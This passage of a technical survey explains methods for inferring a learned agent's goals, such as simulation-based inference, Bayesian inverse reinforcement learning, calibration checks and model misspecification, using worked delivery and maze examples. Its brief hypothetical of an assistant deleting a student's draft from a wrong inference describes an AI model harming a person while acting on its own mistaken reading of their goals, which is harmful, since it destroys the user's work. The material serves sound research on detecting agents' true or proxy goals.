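They name three possible reasons for weak recovery. The parameter may be hard to identify from the record, the flow may be unable to represent the true posterior, or a network used for every user may be less accurate than one fitted to a single user.

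R² for peripheral vision is probably low because the record contains only summaries of search times. Noticing a neighbouring item speeds up a search, but so do shorter fixations and better recall. The number of fixations might separate these explanations, because peripheral vision lets a user inspect fewer items, whereas shorter fixations do not. An observer could test this by adding that number to the simulated records and retraining the network. If R² stayed low, the observer could then try a larger network or more simulations.

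In the typing task, the network recovered the preference for speed over accuracy, the parameter most like a utility weight, with an R² of 0.71. Estimates of this preference kept improving up to about 128 typing trials per user, whereas 16 trials were nearly enough to estimate the finger's motor resources. The real typists completed only 13.5 trials on average, so their estimated preferences are much less certain than their estimated motor resources. An observer can run the same test before studying a learned agent to find out how many episodes are needed to estimate its goal parameters.

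### What current practice recommends

Deistler and colleagues recommend starting with NPE and a normalising flow. They suggest NLE when simulations take a lot of computation and the record has a varying number of independent trials, and NRE in similar cases when computing power for training is very limited. Sequential training suits computationally heavy simulations and a single record, but they advise trying an amortized version first to check that the simulator and prior work.

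They also stress that careful tuning often matters more than the choice of method. For important applications, they suggest running more than one method on the same simulations. If NPE and NLE disagree about a learned agent's goal, at least one of them is wrong, and the observer should find the error before trusting either.

Training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their posteriors is also worthwhile. Deistler and colleagues did this for a model of nerve cells in a crab, with 31 parameters and three million simulations. Each of their five networks was slightly overconfident, but the average was well calibrated. Averaging posteriors that are concentrated on different values gives a wider posterior, which reduces overconfidence.

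There is no reliable rule for the number of simulations. Most successful applications have needed at least a few thousand, but Deistler and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of parameters and the number of simulations across 106 published applications. A practical approach is to train the network on half of the simulated agents, then on all of them. If the loss on new agents is noticeably lower with the full set, more simulations would probably help.

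### Checking the network on simulated agents

The checks below use new simulated agents that the network didn't see in training. The observer knows these agents' goals, which are drawn from the prior. Simulated agents are needed because nobody knows the true posterior for the real agent, so the observer can't compare the network's posterior with it.

#### Parameter recovery

A recovery check plots the estimated goal parameters against the true ones, as in the menu-search study. It shows which parameters the record can determine, but there are two things it doesn't show.

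One is constant bias. Moon and colleagues describe R² as the share of the variation in the estimates that the true values explain. By that definition, a network that always overestimated the weight on time by 0.1 could have an R² of 1. The error would be obvious in a plot of the estimates.

The other is uncertainty. When Moon and colleagues replaced the flow in the typing task with a simpler network that output only a best estimate, it recovered the parameters about as well. A high R² therefore does not show whether the posterior has the right width. A correct posterior can also give an R² of 0.33, because when the record contains little information about a parameter, the correct posterior is wide and its best estimate is often far from the truth.

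#### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration uses ranks to check the whole distribution. For each test agent, the observer draws 99 values of a goal parameter from the network's posterior and counts how many are below the true value. This count is the true value's rank, which can be anything from 0 to 99. If the posterior is correct, the true value is effectively one more draw from it, so all 100 ranks are equally likely. A histogram of the ranks over many test agents should therefore be flat, apart from random variation.

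The shape of the histogram shows what has gone wrong. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value often lies above or below nearly all the draws, so the ranks pile up at both ends. If the posteriors are too wide, the ranks cluster in the middle. If most of the ranks are high, the network tends to underestimate the parameter.

Boelts and colleagues found errors this way that a recovery check had missed. The earlier network, which was trained on 100 billion simulations, recovered the parameters about as well as their method did. But the ranks showed that it systematically underestimated how much evidence people gather before they decide and overestimated the part of the reaction time not spent deciding.

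#### Coverage

A coverage check counts how often the posterior's intervals contain the true value. Suppose the observer computes a 90% interval for each of 100 simulated agents, and 70 of the intervals contain the agent's true weight. A calibrated network would produce about 90 such intervals, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. The observed count is 20 lower, nearly seven standard deviations, so the network is overconfident.

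Detecting smaller errors takes more test agents. A result of 86 out of 100 is only 1.3 standard deviations low and could easily be chance, while 860 out of 1,000 is more than four standard deviations low. Deistler and colleagues say that reliable results typically require between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations. At 10 milliseconds per posterior, an amortized network can process 1,000 agents in ten seconds. In Deistler and colleagues' NLE example, which needed a separate MCMC run for each test, 200 tests took about seven hours.

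With several goal parameters, the observer should check the joint posterior as well as each parameter separately. In situation A, an agent's behaviour depends on β and w only through β(2w − 1), so a high β goes with a weight closer to one half. A network could get the range of each parameter right but miss this relationship. The ranks for β and w would then look fine, although many combinations in the posterior would not fit the record. The joint check takes the smallest region containing 90% of the posterior probability and counts how often the true combination falls inside it.

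A network that ignored the behaviour and always returned the prior would pass both the rank and coverage checks. The test goals come from the prior, so 90% of them lie within its 90% interval. The observer should therefore also compare the network's average loss on the test agents with the prior's. In the earlier table, the true posterior had a loss of 0.67 on the agents with seven short routes, and the prior, which gave each weight a probability of one third, had a loss of 1.10.

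Errors can also cancel out in an average. If the 90% intervals contain the truth for 80% of the agents that pursue the intended goal and 100% of those that pursue a proxy, the overall coverage in a population with equal numbers of each is 90%. The simplest remedy is to repeat the check on the simulated agents that behaved most like the real one. Other tests apply to a single record. In one, a classifier receives a record and a goal, and learns to tell whether the goal is the true one or a draw from the network. If it does better than chance on the real agent's record, the posterior for that record is wrong. Deistler and colleagues used 20,000 additional simulations for this test in the crab study, and they caution that the classifier may be inaccurate.

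#### Posterior predictive simulation

The remaining check uses the real agent's record. The observer draws goals from the posterior, simulates an agent with each goal and compares the simulated records with the real one. In the delivery example, the simulated agents take the short route in 68% of deliveries on average, close to the seven out of ten in the real record.

The comparison is more informative if it includes features that the network did not use. Suppose the real agent took seven short routes in a row and then three long ones. If each choice were independent, all 120 orders of seven short and three long routes would be equally likely, whatever the agent's weight. Only 2 of the 120 contain a single switch between route types, so agents simulated from the posterior that match the count would switch just once only 1.7% of the time. The observer should then suspect that the real agent's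 behaviour changed during the record, which the simulator does not allow for.

An incorrect posterior can also pass this check. A network that put all its probability on a weight of 0.8 would be overconfident, but agents simulated with that weight would take 7.7 short routes on average, which also fits the record well. The check also cannot distinguish cheese-seekers from corner-seekers if the cheese was in the corner of every recorded maze.

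### When the simulator is wrong

Checks on simulated agents are only a guide to real agents if the simulator correctly models how goals produce behaviour. Suppose all simulated delivery agents have β = 2, while the real agent has β = 4 and a weight on time of 0.65. As shown earlier, this agent behaves in situation A exactly like a simulated agent with a weight of 0.8. After enough deliveries, a well-trained network will put almost all the posterior probability close to 0.8. The network can have perfect recovery, ranks and coverage on simulated agents and still be wrong about this one. The posterior predictive check will also succeed in situation A, because the simulated agents reproduce the real agent's choices there.

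The pointing-and-clicking study gives some idea of how large the difference can be in practice. Separate experiments had measured three of the parameters for the 20 real users, and Moon and colleagues compared these measurements with the network's estimates.

| Parameter | R² for simulated users | R² for real users |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in vision | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Noise in movement | 0.38 | 0.37 |
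| Precision of the internal clock | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The separate measurements also contain errors, so the simulator may not be the only cause of the drop in the first row. Still, visual noise was the best recovered of these three parameters in simulated users and the worst in real ones, which nobody could have predicted from the simulated tests alone.

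## How the two approaches compare and when to use each

Simulation-based inference and Bayesian IRL are different ways of computing the same posterior. Both combine a prior over goals with a behaviour model, so if the prior, the behaviour model and the record are the same, the correct answer is too. For the delivery agent that took seven short routes in ten, counting simulated agents and multiplying action probabilities both gave a probability of about two thirds that the weight was 0.8. If the two approaches disagree under the same assumptions, at least one of the calculations contains an error.

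The choice still matters because each way of computing the posterior limits which assumptions and records an observer can use. The table shows the usual pattern.

| | IRL with an explicit likelihood | Amortized SBI |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Must give a probability for each recorded action | Any program that generates behaviour |
| Record | States and actions, step by step | Anything the simulator can reproduce, including summaries |
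| Main computation | Planning and sampling for each agent studied | Simulation and training before the observer studies any agent |
| Number of goal parameters | One to hundreds | Usually a few, sometimes dozens |
| New environment | Recalculate the action values | Simulate and train again, unless the training environments covered it |

### Where the differences matter

**Behaviour models.** Suppose a maze has a junction where left and right lead to the cheese equally fast. Half of the mice trained to find cheese always turn left there, and the other half always turn right. An observer sees one mouse turn left ten times out of ten. Half of all cheese-seekers would produce this record, so its probability for a cheese-seeker is one half. A Boltzmann-rational formula treats each turn as a separate coin toss and gives a probability of 1/1,024. If a rival goal, such as staying close to the left-hand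 wall, would make ten left turns certain, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of 1,024 to 1 in the rival's favour, when the correct ratio is 2 to 1.

In this maze, the observer could correct the formula by averaging over the two habits. But a neural network can pick up more habits in training than anyone could list. An inference network trained on many separately trained agents accounts for these habits automatically, because its training data includes agents with the same goal but different habits.

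This advantage disappears if the simulated agents all come from one shared policy without memory. Such a policy gives the action values for any goal, and a Boltzmann choice rule turns them into action probabilities. The observer can multiply the probabilities of the recorded actions to get the likelihood, so it doesn't need an inference network.

**Computation.** Suppose that simulating agents and training a network for SBI takes 40 hours, while Bayesian IRL takes 2 hours per agent. SBI is then faster for more than 20 agents, and calibration checks alone can easily require more than that. A coverage check on 100 simulated agents would take 200 hours with this form of IRL, but under nine hours with a variational method that takes five minutes per agent. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which IRL method the observer would use.

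**Number of goal parameters.** With an explicit likelihood, the observer can often calculate how each parameter affects the fit and adjust hundreds of parameters together. This is how ValueWalk handles a grid with 144 states. An SBI network has to learn from examples how each parameter affects behaviour. The crab model mentioned earlier had 31 parameters and used three million simulations, which would be impractical if each simulation were a separate reinforcement learning run.

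**New environments.** If someone moves a wall in the maze, an observer using IRL recalculates the action values and applies the same formula. The posterior from the old maze can serve as the prior for the new one. An amortized network trained only on the old maze may treat a detour around the new wall as evidence about the mouse's goal. The observer can avoid this by training the network on simulated agents in many mazes, with the layout as an input.

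### Inferring rewards from a summary

The formulas in the IRL section require every state and action, but many records are incomplete. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) give the example of a commuter who chooses a route partly for its scenery. They ask what an observer could learn about the commuter's tastes from the length of the journey alone.

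In principle, the observer can still calculate a likelihood by adding up every path that could have produced the summary:

P(summary | θ) = Σ P(summary | path) × P(path | θ).

The delivery example was a small case of this. An observer who knew that the agent took seven short routes, but not in which order, multiplied the probability of one sequence by 120, the number of possible orders. In a large environment there are too many paths to sum over, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also propose two approximations, both of which train an agent for a candidate θ and simulate its behaviour.

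The Monte Carlo approximation averages P(summary | path) over the simulated paths. If each path has exactly one summary, this average is the fraction of simulated paths whose summary matches the observed one. When no path matches, the estimate is zero, and the suggested fix is to add a small constant. The other approximation is a form of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). In both cases, a statistical model's predictions for untried values of θ guide the choice of which value to try next, which reduces the number of training runs needed.

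They tested all three methods on grids where an agent walks from the edge to the centre across different types of terrain, such as swamp or forest. The observer sees only the starting square and the number of steps, and has to infer how much the agent dislikes each type of terrain. On grids 9 and 11 squares wide, the exact method was practical only after they excluded paths longer than 12 steps, which removed 3% and 7% of the observations. Over 30 runs, they found no statistically significant difference in how accurately the methods recovered the rewards or predicted path lengths. All three beat random guessing. On larger grids, only the approximations were practical, and they still recovered the rewards reliably.

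The posterior was useful in one example with two types of terrain because it showed that the path lengths determined the ratio between the two penalties well but left their overall size uncertain. A single best estimate would not have shown this.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also inferred three characteristics of real computer users from how long the users took to find an item in a menu. The table compares the best-fitting simulated user with the real ones.

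| Average per search | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Time, item present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Time, item absent | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Eye movements, item present | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Eye movements, item absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The model was fitted only to the times, and it reproduces them fairly well. But it makes about 40% too many eye movements when the item is present and about 26% too few when it is absent, so the simulated users seem to reach roughly the right times by a somewhat different process from real users. Someone who infers a learned agent's goal from its scores or completion times could likewise get a model that matches those numbers but behaves differently from the agent, so they should keep at least some detailed records to check the result.

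These methods use simulation but are not amortized, because the observer has to train new agents for each new record. When full paths are available, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski expect their exact method to give much the same posterior as ordinary Bayesian IRL, and ABC to be slower than specialised methods. Simulation is therefore most useful when the record is incomplete. The observer also has to know how the summary was made, or be able to work it out from some cases with full paths.

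### A trained network compared with two search methods

Lu and colleagues compared their inference network, which learns from simulated agents with known utility weights, with two methods based on IRL. The projection method picks a set of weights at random, trains an agent on them and compares the agent's rewards with those in the demonstrations, repeating this until the rewards match. Multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning (MWAL) also trains an agent on each set of weights, but uses the comparison to improve the next set. If the demonstrator collects more of some reward than the trained agent does, MWAL increases the weight on that reward.

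Two of the three test environments, Deep Sea Treasure and the road-crossing game Traffic, appeared earlier. In the third, Item Gathering, an agent collects coloured items alongside another agent that prefers red ones. One of the first agent's weights represents how much it values the other agent's success, and this weight is negative for a competitive agent.

| Environment | Network faster than projection by | Network faster than MWAL by | Accuracy compared with projection | Accuracy compared with MWAL |
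|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 95% | 88% | 20% higher | 42% higher |
| Traffic | 88% | 68% | Error 95% lower | Error 98% lower |
| Item Gathering | 82% | 50% | Error 75% lower | Error 75% lower |

The times include training the simulated agent and the network, and "95% faster" presumably means the network took 95% less time. In Deep Sea Treasure, an estimate counts as correct if it leads to the same treasure as the true weights, and all of the network's estimates were correct. In the other two environments, the error is the squared difference between the rewards an agent earns with the estimated weights and with the true ones. Both measures rightly exclude differences in the weights that do not affect behaviour.

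The speed advantage comes from reusing one agent for all the weights. The projection method and MWAL train a new agent from scratch for each guess at the weights, but IRL doesn't require this. Either could use a shared policy that takes the weights as an input.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret because the network was trained on the same mix of mistakes that the tests contained, while the other two methods wrongly assume that the demonstrations are optimal. Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann-rational likelihood would have been a stronger competitor, since it also allows for mistakes, but the study does not include it.

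The tests were also narrow. In Deep Sea Treasure, Lu and colleagues tested the network on the same grid of weights they had trained it on, although with new demonstrations. In each of the other environments, they tested four sets of weights. The results show that a network can recover weights quickly when its simulated agents make the right kinds of mistakes, but they do not show that SBI is generally more accurate than IRL.

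In Item Gathering, the network correctly gave the competitive agent a negative weight on the other agent's success, while the projection method did not. MWAL's update multiplies each weight by a positive number, so it cannot turn a positive weight into a negative one. An observer using such a method would have to allow for hostile motives from the start.

### Why squared error gives a single answer

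Lu and colleagues train their network to minimise the squared difference between the estimated and true weights. It therefore outputs one set of weights, with no measure of uncertainty. For any record x, the average squared error of an estimate c is

E[(θ − c)² | x] = Var(θ | x) + (c − E[θ | x])².

The network cannot change the variance, so its best output is the posterior mean, E[θ | x]. For the delivery agent with seven short routes in ten, the mean is about 0.70, which is not one of the possible weights in that example (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8). The mean also does not show that 0.5 is still a serious possibility.

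This is easy to change, because the observer can use the same pairs of weights and behaviour to train an NPE network instead.

### Supervised Reward Inference

Sometimes an observer needs only the posterior mean. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards from behaviour without a behaviour model. Their method, SRI, appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

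For each training task, SRI needs some recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network turns the behaviour into a list of numbers that describes the task. Another part uses this list to predict the reward in any state. The observer therefore doesn't have to choose a list of goal parameters. The labelled states can include ones the agent never visited in the recorded behaviour.

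SRI also minimises squared error, so it aims at the posterior mean of the reward in each state, written R̄. This is enough for someone who wants to help the agent achieve its goal. Return is a sum of rewards, so for any policy π,

E[ V(π; R) ] = V(π; R̄).

The left side is the policy's return averaged over the reward functions the agent might have, and the right side is the policy's return under the average reward function, R̄. A policy that is best for R̄ is therefore best on average over the posterior.

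The mean reward is not enough for someone who wants to know what the agent is pursuing. If the cheese was in the corner of every recorded maze, the posterior might assign a probability of one half each to "cheese" and "corner" as the goal. In a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, the mean reward is then 0.5 for the cheese and 0.5 for the corner. SRI would give the same output for a mouse known to value both equally. A developer would want to distinguish a mouse with mixed motives from one that may have entirely the wrong goal.

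#### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, SRI's predicted rewards converge to the posterior mean and the policies that are optimal for them become as good as the available behaviour allows. The proof requires that:

- the state and action spaces are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and returns are bounded
- reward functions are continuous
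- the possible networks vary smoothly enough, and one of them represents the posterior mean exactly
- training finds the lowest possible loss
- the labelled states cover the whole state space
- the new agent's behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour

The theorem doesn't establish how many tasks are enough, and nobody can normally confirm that training a large network has found the lowest possible loss. The last condition is the hardest to meet in goal inference. SRI can handle almost any kind of mistake without a description of it, but only if the agents in the training data make that kind of mistake.

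#### How well SRI worked

The main experiments use a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target or pick up an object and place it there. In most of them, SRI trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. Schwarzer and colleagues then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and measured how close it got to the target, on a scale from 0 (no closer than at the start) to 1 (all the way).

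In one test, the demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the target without picking up the object. Policies trained on SRI's rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods that learn from the demonstrations alone, including one form of IRL, scored zero or less.

In another test, the arm circled around the wrong place. The results depended strongly on the amount of training data.

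| Training data | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The imitation methods again scored zero or less, but their problem was much harder. They were given demonstrations of a single task and relied on these being reasonably good, whereas SRI had learned from many tasks with known rewards how the demonstrations related to the target. The comparison therefore shows the value of such labelled examples, but it does not show that SRI is a better algorithm for the same data.

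A benchmark of small grid worlds allows a fairer comparison. Shah and colleagues (2019) had developed a method for it that learns a model of the agent's planner from pairs of rewards and policies, then searches for the reward that would make this model produce the observed policy. This resembles the approach that Mindermann and Armstrong considered promising. SRI learned from the same kind of pairs but predicted the reward directly from the policy. It did at least as well for all six types of agent, with and without added random mistakes. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that SRI avoids the errors that come from learning an imperfect planner and then inverting it. However, both methods were given each agent's complete policy, which contains much more information than a few recorded runs.

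SRI also worked when the agent's mistakes were consistent. In some reaching tasks, the arm always went to a fixed offset from the target or to the target's mirror image. SRI recovered nearly optimal policies when the target could be worked out from the mistaken position. Labelled examples can therefore resolve even the ambiguity between a reward and its reverse that Mindermann and Armstrong identified, provided the new agent relates goals to behaviour in the same way as the agents in those examples.

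When SRI failed, it was usually because the labelled states left out regions that the new policy could explore. SRI sometimes predicted high rewards there by mistake, and the policy exploited the error. An observer who wants to predict a learned agent's behaviour in unusual situations should therefore label states from those situations too.

### Methods that combine learning with a likelihood

Some methods fall between IRL and SBI, using a network for the slow part of the calculation and keeping an explicit formula for the rest.

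#### Learning the agent's decisions

The slow part of Bayesian IRL is working out what an agent with a given goal would do. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) train a network to do this for people who aim at a target, for example by throwing a bean bag. The person sees the distance imprecisely, combines this impression with a prior belief about likely distances, and chooses the throw with the lowest expected loss. The actual throw differs somewhat from the intended one.

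The network takes in the person's parameters and their impression of the distance, and outputs the intended throw. It needs no examples of correct decisions, because training minimises the person's expected cost. The observer then gets a likelihood by adding a formula for the variation in actual throws. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses this likelihood to sample the parameters. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 samples for a person with 60 trials took 10 seconds. On 100 simulated datasets where the best decision has an exact formula, estimates made with the network were as accurate as those made with the formula.

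This method amortizes the agent's decision problem, while NPE amortizes the observer's inference. The observer can therefore change the prior over parameters or analyse any number of trials without retraining the network. But the observer must write down how intended actions become recorded ones.

The posterior also revealed an ambiguity that a point estimate would have missed. Someone may throw short because they believe the target is close or because they particularly dislike overshooting. Straub and colleagues found that these explanations were hard to tell apart when visibility was always the same. In a simulation with a related cost on effort, splitting 90 trials between two levels of visibility gave more precise estimates than using all 90 at one level. This helps because prior beliefs matter more when the target is hard to see, while the cost of a given throw stays the same. An observer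 could likewise vary the quality of a learned agent's sensor readings to separate the agent's beliefs from its goals.

Inverse rational control applies the same idea to sequences of actions. The observer trains one policy that takes as input both the goal parameters and the agent's possibly wrong assumptions about its environment. The observer then looks for the inputs that make the recorded actions most probable. Because the policy is a neural network, the observer can calculate how the likelihood changes with each input and adjust them all together. If some of the agent's observations are missing from the record, the observer has to average the likelihood over what the agent might have seen.

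#### Letting a network propose goals

An observer who has a likelihood but finds MCMC too slow can use an NPE network to propose goals and then correct its answer. This is called importance sampling. The observer draws goals from the network's distribution q(θ | x) and gives each draw the weight

p(x | θ) × p(θ) / q(θ | x).

The correction gives a low weight to goals that the network proposes too often and a high weight to those it proposes too rarely. For example, the overconfident network in the previous section gave the delivery agent's three possible weights, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, probabilities of 0.010, 0.040 and 0.950. Out of 1,000 draws, these weights appear about 10, 40 and 950 times. After the correction, their shares are 0.005, 0.330 and 0.664, which is the true posterior.

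The correction reduces precision, because the 40 draws at 0.5 now carry a third of the total weight. By the usual formula, the 1,000 weighted draws are worth only about 313 draws from the true posterior. A very low number is a sign that the network's distribution is poor. But if the network gives a plausible goal almost no probability, there may be no draws of that goal to reweight, and the number may not be low. Importance sampling also corrects only the network's errors. If the likelihood is wrong about the kinds of mistakes the agent makes, the corrected posterior will be wrong too.

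#### Contrastive goal inference

Some goals, such as the finished arrangement a robot is trying to build, are easier to show in a picture than to describe with a few numbers. A contrastive network can learn to score how well such a goal fits a record of behaviour. In training, it receives one record and several goals, only one of which is the agent's real goal, and learns to score that one highest.

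If the other goals come from the prior, the ideal score f(x, θ) equals the log-likelihood plus a term that is the same for every goal. For a list of candidate goals, the posterior is therefore

p(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) × exp(f(x, θ)).

This is closely related to neural ratio estimation, which compares one goal and one record at a time. It doesn't have to produce a distribution over pictures, but the observer must supply a list of candidate goals, which may omit the real one.

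### A procedure for choosing

A practitioner can usually settle on a method by answering these questions in order.

1. **Does the record contain the states and actions?** If it contains only scores, times or other summaries, use simulation. For one record and few parameters, ABC may be enough. If it does contain them, continue.

2. **Is there a short list of candidate goals?** If planning is possible, solve the environment once for each goal and calculate the likelihoods directly. For the mouse that may be seeking cheese or the corner, this means two planning problems per maze, and no inference network is needed.

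3. **Can a formula describe how agents with the same goal differ?** If a Boltzmann-rational model with an unknown β seems adequate, use Bayesian IRL. If separately trained agents have different lasting habits, use SBI with a population that includes them. Training a few dozen agents on the same reward is a practical way to find out.

4. **How many goal parameters are there?** For a reward with hundreds of parameters, use IRL with gradients, or SRI if labelled examples are available and the mean reward is sufficient. For a handful of utility weights, either approach can work.

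5. **How many posteriors will the project need?** Count the simulated agents for calibration checks and any saved versions of the real agent from different stages of training. If there are hundreds, use NPE or a fast variational method. If there are only a few, training an inference network may not be worthwhile.

6. **Will the environment change?** If so, prefer a method that recalculates action values, or include the expected range of environments in the simulations.

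When planning is the only obstacle to Bayesian IRL, it is worth training a policy that takes the goal as an input before choosing between the two methods. The policy is useful for either one, because the observer can use it to calculate likelihoods for Bayesian IRL or to generate training data for NPE. The observer can also easily use it to simulate a few dozen agents with known goals and compare the two methods' posteriors. These should agree closely if both methods use the same choice rule and prior. If they don't, the observer can use the known goals to help find which calculation is wrong.

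## What happens when the simulated agents differ from the real one

Two methods that use the same behaviour model also share its errors, so they can agree closely and both be wrong. A behaviour model p(x | θ) is misspecified if no setting of its parameters θ reproduces p\*(x), the real agent's distribution over behaviour records x.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of misspecification for simulation-based inference, under which a model is also misspecified if the behaviour it generates across the whole prior is too far from the real behaviour. Even if a simulator can reproduce the real agent, the network gets few relevant examples to learn from when the right goal has very low probability under the prior.

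### Where the mismatch comes from

The table gives an example of each main source of misspecification.

| What the model gets wrong | Example | Likely false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | A mouse that looks only three steps ahead passes a turning that leads to cheese | It has little interest in cheese |
| Objectives | A delivery agent likes short routes in themselves, but the model includes only time and safety | It cares a lot about time |
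| Dynamics or beliefs | The agent wrongly believes that the short route is closed | It cares a lot about safety |
| Prior | The agent weighs time and safety equally, but the prior allows only weights on time above 0.6 | Its weight on time is just above 0.6 |
| Habits left by training | The agent sometimes takes the short route whatever its goal | It cares a lot about time |

A wrong model of an agent's irrationality harms reward inference more than the irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of the agent's irrationality with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than changing the type of irrationality did. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent looks at most four steps ahead, so it goes to a reward at the bottom without ever considering the reward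 at the top. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

A more elaborate model of a person's mistakes is no safer if it assumes the wrong kind of mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumes instead that the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student likes writing late at night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

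### A habit that looks like a preference

Suppose a delivery agent gives time and safety equal weight, so w = 0.5, and β = 2 as before. In situation A, where the short route is faster and the long one safer, it would take each route half the time. But training has left it with a habit, and on 40% of deliveries it takes the short route without weighing anything. It therefore takes the short route with probability

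0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The observer's model has no habits. After 100 deliveries, 70 of them by the short route, the likelihood of w = 0.8 divided by that of w = 0.5 is

(0.7685 / 0.5)⁷⁰ × (0.2315 / 0.5)³⁰ ≈ 1,080.

An observer who began by considering the two weights equally likely is now 99.9% sure of the wrong one. Allowing every weight between 0 and 1 does not solve the problem. An agent without habits takes the short route 70% of the time if w is 0.71, so the estimate settles at 0.71. The table shows what happens as the record grows, if the agent keeps taking the short route in 70% of deliveries and the prior on w is uniform.

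| Deliveries in A | Odds of w = 0.8 against w = 0.5 | 95% interval if w can take any value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 1 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 1,080 to 1 | 0.61 to 0.82 |
| 1,000 | about 2 × 10³⁰ to 1 | 0.68 to 0.75 |

With ten deliveries, the interval is wide enough to include the true weight, but with 100 or more it no longer does. Nothing in the record reveals the error, because an agent with w = 0.71 and no habit would behave exactly the same way in situation A.

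The two agents behave differently in situation B, where the short route saves no time. The real agent takes it 56% of the time there, while an agent with w = 0.71 and no habit would take it 36% of the time. Yet adding deliveries in B to the record makes the estimate worse. With equal numbers of deliveries in A and B, the best-fitting weight on time rises to 0.81, because the model can fit the frequent short routes in B only by raising that weight. An agent with a weight of 0.81 would take the short route 78% of the time in A and 41% in B, so the model now predicts the wrong rate in both situations.

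The same record could have another cause. Suppose the agent has no habit, but the long route is closed on 40% of days and the log omits the closures. The agent would again take the short route 70% of the time in A and 56% in B. Here, the observer is wrong about the agent's options. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that this kind of error can be catastrophic.

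### Why the posterior settles on a wrong value

In general, as the record grows, the posterior concentrates on the parameters that minimise

KL( p\*(x) ‖ p(x | θ) ),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's behaviour from the real behaviour. For one delivery in situation A, if the model gives the short route probability p, the divergence is

0.7 × log(0.7 / p) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / (1 − p)).

The divergence is zero when p is 0.7, so the estimate settles at w = 0.71. If the only candidate weights are 0.8 and 0.5, their divergences are about 0.012 and 0.082. Each delivery therefore adds an average of about 0.07, the difference between them, to the log odds of the wrong weight, 0.8, and its odds grow exponentially with the number of deliveries.

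Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, note that MCMC converges on this best-fitting value, and that a similar result holds for the simplest forms of approximate Bayesian computation. They call the value wrong but interpretable, because it is the model's closest match to the behaviour. But even if the behaviour matches closely, the inferred goal may not be close to the real one.

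### How far the inferred reward can be from the true one

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct behaviour model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the divergence between the real and assumed action probabilities, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

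Their first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any assumed model and any record, they can construct a real agent that is as close to the model as they like, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. They do this by biasing the agent slightly towards exactly the actions in the record. Each bias can be so narrow that it barely changes the agent's overall behaviour, yet the record consists entirely of the biased actions.

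Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice. A real driver would have to favour a steering angle of exactly 12.3 degrees while almost never choosing 12.2 or 12.4. Their main result is a bound that excludes such cases:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2 / c) × E[ KL(real policy ‖ assumed policy) ].

Here θ\* is the true parameter vector and θ̃ is the inferred one. The average on the right is over the states the real agent visits. The bound requires both policies to be strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which this condition fails. They also assume that a single reward fits the real agent best.

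In the delivery example, c is 1.68 for the assumed model and the divergence is 0.082, so the formula allows an error in w of up to 0.31. The actual error is 0.21. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this agent, because its habit violates log-concavity for weights below about 0.39. The example shows that an error proportional to the model's error can still be large. If the goal has little effect on behaviour, c is small and the bound is even weaker.

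Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, and they derived a natural bias from human demonstrations. In these tests, small errors in the behaviour model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

#### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) assume that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly, and work out which differences between the real and assumed behaviour models are harmless. A difference can count as harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

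| Assumed agent | Condition for the right optimal policies | Condition for the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
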